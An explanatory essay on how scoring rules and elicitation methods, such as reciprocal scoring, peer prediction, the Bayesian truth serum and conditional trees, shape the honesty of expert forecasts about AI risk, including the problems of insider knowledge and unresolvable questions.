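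Delaying disclosure has the same effect as concealment. Suppose an AI system breaches a government website in June and the company responsible tells the government in September. A question on whether the public will learn of such a breach by the end of August resolves as "no", so the forecasters who gave the lowest probabilities get the best scores, even though the breach had already happened. An employee who knew about the breach and the company's plans could honestly have reported almost 0%. The scoring rule would have correctly rewarded that report, but a reader who took it as a measure of safety would have been badly misled.

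The organiser can reduce this problem by separating the date of the incident from the date of its discovery. A question might ask whether an incident will occur by the end of the year and become public within the following two years. Experts then wait longer for their scores, but a company can no longer change the answer by holding back a report for a few months. The organiser can also ask separately how likely an incident is to become public if it happens, so that readers can see how much of a low forecast comes from expected secrecy.

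### Company insiders

Employees of AI companies often know the answer to a question before it closes, and a proper score rewards them for reporting it. If outsiders give an unreleased model a 50% chance of passing a benchmark threshold and an employee has seen the result, the employee can collect $1,000, while an honest outsider expects $750. The organiser gets an accurate forecast but has paid the employee to reveal confidential information.

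Betting markets offer far larger sums. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million on the prediction market Polymarket. The bets were on search trends, not AI models (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). Google told Axios that the engineer had used a tool open to all employees and had seriously breached its policies (*Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*, 2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such markets in the United States, filed a parallel civil suit (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket*).

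OpenAI dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI said its policies forbid using such information for personal gain, including on prediction markets, but did not name the employee or describe the trades. Others may have done the same. Tech Times's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Unusual Whales identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events. One cluster of 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced a web browser. These patterns don't prove that anyone traded on inside knowledge.

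Some prediction markets have welcomed insiders on the grounds that their bets make prices more informative, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. This argument has some merit if the only goal is an accurate number, but it is weaker for questions about incidents, because the people with the best information are often those who can cause an incident, prevent it or delay its disclosure.

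An expert panel can ask members to skip questions about their own employer. The rule should cover all such questions from the start. If employees can choose which ones to skip, someone who usually answers but suddenly skips a question about next month's model reveals that there is something to know. The organiser can score skipped questions using the panel's average forecast, so that skipping does not affect a member's standing.

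Waivers deprive the panel of some of its best-informed forecasts. To keep them, an organiser can collect insiders' forecasts without paying for accuracy and publish them separately, labelled with each forecaster's employer. This removes the reward for revealing secrets, but insiders still have an outside stake, so readers should expect their forecasts to favour the company. Panel members should also declare shares and funding, since someone who owns stock in a rival company has a stake in the question too.

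## Questions that cannot be checked in time

Panel members who have disclosed their shareholdings and funding still need a reason to think carefully about their forecasts for 2100. A scoring rule can give them one only if they expect to see the outcome and to care about the payment then. Many questions about AI risk don't meet this condition, because the outcome won't be known for decades or because the event would leave no one alive to be paid.

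Delaying payment weakens the incentive to report honestly, but an honest report still gives the expert the highest expected payment. At an interest rate of 5%, $1,000 paid in 2100 is worth about $27 today. If the payment is $1,000 × (1 − Brier penalty), an expert who believes 3% but reports 0% expects to lose about 2 cents in today's money, compared with 90 cents if the payment were immediate.

Forecasts are distorted when the catastrophe in question would prevent payment. Suppose an expert believes there is a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of the year. The organiser can pay only if humanity survives, so an honest report is worth 0.97 × $999.10 = $969.13 and a report of 0% is worth 0.97 × $1,000 = $970. Reporting 0% is the best choice for any belief short of certainty, because the expert never faces the penalty for being wrong. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post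 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the same applies to praise and trophies.

Smaller disasters produce a milder version of this effect. If a dollar is worth a tenth as much to the expert after the event as it would be otherwise, someone who believes the probability is 3% does best to report 0.3%. In the earlier example, where an agency counted incidents ten times as heavily, the best report for the same belief rose to 24%.

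For a near deadline, the organiser can solve the problem by paying part of the money in advance. An expert who reports 3% immediately gets the $59.10 due in either case, and another $940 if the year passes safely. This works less well for distant deadlines, because the expert has to wait decades for the second payment. If that payment came in 2100, the expert would do best to report 97%, unless the organiser added 74 years of interest.

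### Predicting another team's median

*Intersubjective scoring* compares a forecast with other people's answers, which the organiser can collect this week. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a version for skilled forecasters:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that don't communicate.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
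3. The organiser pays each forecaster more the smaller the squared distance between their prediction and that median.

Honesty is an equilibrium because anyone who expects the other team to research the question and answer honestly will have the same best guess for that team's median as for the truth.

Rewarding forecasters for matching each other can produce more than one equilibrium. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. It would be an equilibrium for all three to say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. To rule out the first two, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the serious work, that the others know somebody does, and that everyone who does the work will reach the same number.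 The last assumption is hard to accept for AI risk, where well-informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more.

Private information is another problem. In Karger and colleagues' formal model, forecasters care about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, so their best report is

(α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others' reports) / (α + π).

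Both estimates equal the forecaster's own evidence, so honesty is optimal. But this result relies on forecasters starting out with no information in common.

If experts do share information, reciprocal scoring can lead them to ignore everything else they know. Suppose a published estimate puts the number of serious AI incidents by 2050 at 100, and each expert also does a private study and trusts it as much as the published figure. An expert whose study gives 200 therefore believes 150, and expects the other experts' studies to average 150 too. Honest colleagues would move only halfway from 100 towards their own studies, so the expert expects their reports to average 125 and does best to report 125. But the others can reason in the same way, which lowers the expected average to 112.5, and each further round of this reasoning brings it closer to 100, the only stable answer. If the experts cared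 equally about the truth and the prize, the one whose study gives 200 would report 133, somewhat closer to their actual belief of 150.

Karger and colleagues suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it should take it into account. Large teams don't help with a company's confidential test results, which the other team has almost no chance of finding. The organiser also has to keep team membership secret, since two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number.

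### Testing reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues compared reciprocal scoring with scoring against outcomes. The 1,284 participants left after exclusions forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. Each person gave five quantiles per question. One group competed on accuracy for five $100 prizes. Another competed for the same prizes by getting closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. The table shows each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

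| Group | People | Error of the 50% quantile | Error of all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the error of the 50% quantile, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against outcomes (p = 0.40) and better than the control (p = 0.001). On the secondary measure, the sum of the squared distances from all five quantiles to the result, it did worse than scoring against outcomes (p = 0.03). But the secondary measure is improper, because a forecaster minimises its expected value by giving their mean for every quantile. The group scored against outcomes often gave narrower ranges. Its typical range for new COVID-19 cases in India was 74,000 to 158,000, compared with 65,000 to 197,000 under reciprocal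 scoring. That group's advantage on the secondary measure may therefore partly reflect narrower ranges rather than better forecasts.

The experiment was also an easy test of reciprocal scoring, because the superforecasters whom participants had to predict were competing for accuracy on real outcomes. The results suggest that people work about as hard to match a good panel as to predict real outcomes, but they don't show what happens when neither the participants nor the panel will ever be scored against an outcome.

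Karger and colleagues' second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted each other's forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths under 13 possible policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but they badly underestimated the number of deaths. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, while the official counts were almost 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

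### Reciprocal scores and views on AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would forecast. The organisers scored only these predictions, so participants had no reason to shift their own forecasts towards the crowd, but also no direct reward for getting them right. The tournament also rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts of intermediate events, such as a limited nuclear exchange.

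In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar reports that people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The table gives median forecasts of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from AI by 2100. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
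|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth by reciprocal score | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts in the top fifth by reciprocal score | 3% | 0.24% |

The top fifth included only five experts, too few to justify much trust in the lower figures. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

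A simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. When most participants give low estimates, anyone who expects them to share a high estimate will get a poor reciprocal score, even if the high estimate is correct.

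### Asking for an answer as well as a prediction

In *peer prediction*, the organiser asks people only for their own answers and uses each answer to predict somebody else's. Suppose reviewers read a company's safety report and say whether they found a serious flaw. The organiser knows from experience that a second reviewer has a 70% chance of finding a flaw if the first found one, and a 20% chance if the first did not. The organiser treats an answer of "flaw" as a 70% forecast that another, randomly chosen reviewer will say "flaw", and an answer of "no flaw" as a 20% forecast. The reviewer's penalty is the Brier score of that forecast.

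| Situation | Expected penalty for "flaw" | Expected penalty for "no flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Found a flaw, others honest | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Found no flaw, others honest | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Others always say "no flaw" | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Others always say "flaw" | 0.09 | 0.64 |

Honesty is an equilibrium because the Brier score is proper and a truthful answer makes the organiser enter the probability the reviewer actually believes. But if everyone says "no flaw" without opening the report, each reviewer's penalty is only 0.04, compared with an average of 0.18 when everyone is honest.

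Reviewers can end up in a bad equilibrium without conspiring. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, describe earlier methods of this kind as a "clever majority vote" that can reward superficial work. In their essay-grading example, a grader who judges quality approves a good essay 70% of the time, while a grader who checks only grammar approves a well-written essay 90% of the time. Two graders therefore agree 58% of the time if both judge quality and 82% of the time if both check only grammar. They always agree if both look only at the essay's length.

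Experts may hide what they know if they are rewarded for agreeing with others. Most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa, so someone who knows it is Maine may still say Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest asking experts for both their own answer and the answer they expect from less informed people, and paying more for the harder information. This requires experts to know what non-experts think, which is plausible in the Florida example, but in a dispute about AI risk each side may regard the other as less informed.

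The *Bayesian truth serum*, proposed by Dražen Prelec in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for the share of people who will give each answer. The organiser scores the prediction with a logarithmic rule and adds a reward for the answer, equal to

ln(actual share giving that answer / geometric average of the predicted shares).

People therefore earn a higher score for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose half of a large panel finds a flaw. Those who found it predict that 70% of the panel will answer "flaw", and the rest predict 20%. The geometric average of these predictions is 37.4%, so answering "flaw" earns ln(0.5/0.374) = 0.29. By the same calculation, answering "no flaw" earns 0.02.

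Reviewers who found a flaw don't know in advance that half the panel did. They expect 70% to say "flaw" and know that colleagues who found nothing will predict a lower share, so they expect "flaw" to be more common than the average prediction. Reviewers who found no flaw can reason the same way about their own answer, so honesty is an equilibrium in a large panel. Another equilibrium is for everyone to toss a coin and predict an even split. Both answers then score zero, which is less than honest answers score on average. But if everyone swaps "flaw" and "no flaw", they score exactly as much as if they were honest.

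*Choice matching*, proposed by Cvitanić and colleagues in 2019, also asks each person for an answer and a prediction of others' answers. A person's score depends partly on their own prediction and partly on the predictions of others who chose the same answer. A reviewer who found a flaw thinks 70% is the right prediction, so they want to be matched with others who predict 70%, who are the people who honestly say "flaw". The panel supplies the 70% and 20% figures, which the organiser had to know under peer prediction. However, if everyone says "no flaw" and predicts that everyone will, they all get perfect scores, so nobody has a reason to change.

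Methods such as the Bayesian truth serum need people to agree on how evidence relates to other people's answers, even if they have seen different evidence. Experts on AI risk often disagree about this. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the truth serum made people more honest in online surveys, but getting people to report their own experience honestly is an easier test than eliciting a forecast for 2100.

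### Markets that settle themselves

Reciprocal scoring can discard private information because the other team doesn't see it. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, address this by having people forecast in sequence and scoring almost all of them against the final forecast. Each of these reports gets the logarithmic penalty it would receive on average if the final forecast were the true probability. An expert therefore does best by reporting the average final forecast they expect. If the last forecaster is honest and knows everything the expert knows and more, this average equals the expert's own belief, because the expert can't expect that forecaster to disagree in a particular direction. For example, an expert who believes 3% might see a 20% chance that later evidence will raise the final forecast to 10% and an 80% chance that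 it will lower the forecast to 1.25%, which averages to 3%.

The market ends at random after some report, so no forecaster can be sure of being the last, and so free to say anything. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if everyone expects the others to be honest. But somebody with an outside stake might push the forecast up or down. In an ordinary market, other traders can correct the forecast and profit once the outcome is known. Here they profit only if later forecasters correct it too.

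Intersubjective scores can also help an organiser find good forecasters quickly. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, estimates that distinguishing consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 resolved questions. Proxy scoring, which compares forecasts with other forecasts instead of outcomes, could shorten the wait, but it would tend to reject forecasters who disagreed with the proxy and were right.

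### The dispute over "rapid" progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked questions that its own members' future answers will resolve. One of its first surveys described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer. Participants predicted what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each scenario best matched reality.

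The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In their original report, Murphy and colleagues described this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario. Two readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and one of them, writing under a pseudonym, gave a numerical example.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% probability. The expert also thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice is then

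0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%.

The actual question asked for a share of the panel. If the expert expects 90% of members to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% otherwise, the best answer is the mean, 36%, under squared error, which the panel uses. Under absolute error it would be the median, 20%. (Working with whole people on a panel of 57, the critic got 35% and 20%.)

If an expert with these views about the panel answers 23%, their own probability of rapid progress is only about 4%, since 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.043 = 0.23. Another expert could give the same answer because they trust the panel completely and put the probability at 23%, or because they expect about a quarter of members to choose "rapid" whether or not progress is rapid.

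Murphy and colleagues defended the design, saying that they wanted a question they could score and that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, a coauthor, added that a stubborn panelist who would call any progress "rapid" can still usefully predict what the other panelists will say. He also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's results, since several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. The critic accepted that this was only one of 18 questions, but considered it one of the most important because few others covered AI progress as a whole.

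The team corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. That description matches the question, but it is still unclear how participants understood the question. It was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. If some people gave their own probability and others predicted the vote, the 23% average mixes two different quantities.

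The critic suggested asking separately for the expert's own probability of each scenario, the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will agree with the expert if the expert is right. The first answer would have no score but would tell readers what the expert believes. The organiser can score the second in 2030. The organiser can also score the third then if it names a scenario and applies only when that scenario occurs, though somebody would still have to decide which scenario occurred.

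### Scoring the early links

Another approach is to ask about events that will happen sooner. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends using groups of early indicators, with each indicator closely related to the long-run outcome but not to the others. Five benchmark scores that rise together provide little more information than one. An organiser might instead combine a benchmark with a measure of how widely companies use AI and a count of safety failures.

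Early indicators need some connection to the final risk, and a *conditional tree* makes that connection explicit. An illustrative tree by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock starts with a 50% chance that AI will score above 70% on a programming benchmark by 2030. The next question is whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a year by 2045, and the last is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

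| Benchmark passed by 2030? | Growth above 15% by 2045? | Probability of this path | Risk of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22.5% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 27.5% | 8% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| No | No | 45% | 1% |

Multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding the results gives an overall risk of 7.4%. The risk rises to 13.4% if AI passes the benchmark and falls to 1.4% if it doesn't. The organiser can score the benchmark forecast in 2030 with an ordinary proper rule, and everyone learns how the result should change the long-run forecast.

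Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose choosing the early questions by their *evidence ratio*, which is the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches divided by the typical disagreement within each branch. The gap in this example is 12 percentage points, so the ratio would be about 4 if the forecasts had a standard deviation of 4 points on one branch and 2 on the other. A question about which team will win the World Series would have a ratio near zero. The ratio measures how much forecasters think a question matters, so it can be high for a question that they all wrongly consider important.

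As with counts of lesser incidents, the early results can't test the last link. Suppose another expert agrees about the benchmark and economic growth but divides every figure in the last column by ten. This expert's estimate of the overall risk is 0.74% instead of 7.4%, yet the two experts will have identical scores until at least 2070.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would pair each long-run question with a reciprocal one, so forecasters get feedback within days. They acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. An organiser can still use the method to find where two experts disagree. If the experts agree on every early link, the organiser should spend the panel's time on their reasons for the last one, since no score will settle it before the decision is due.
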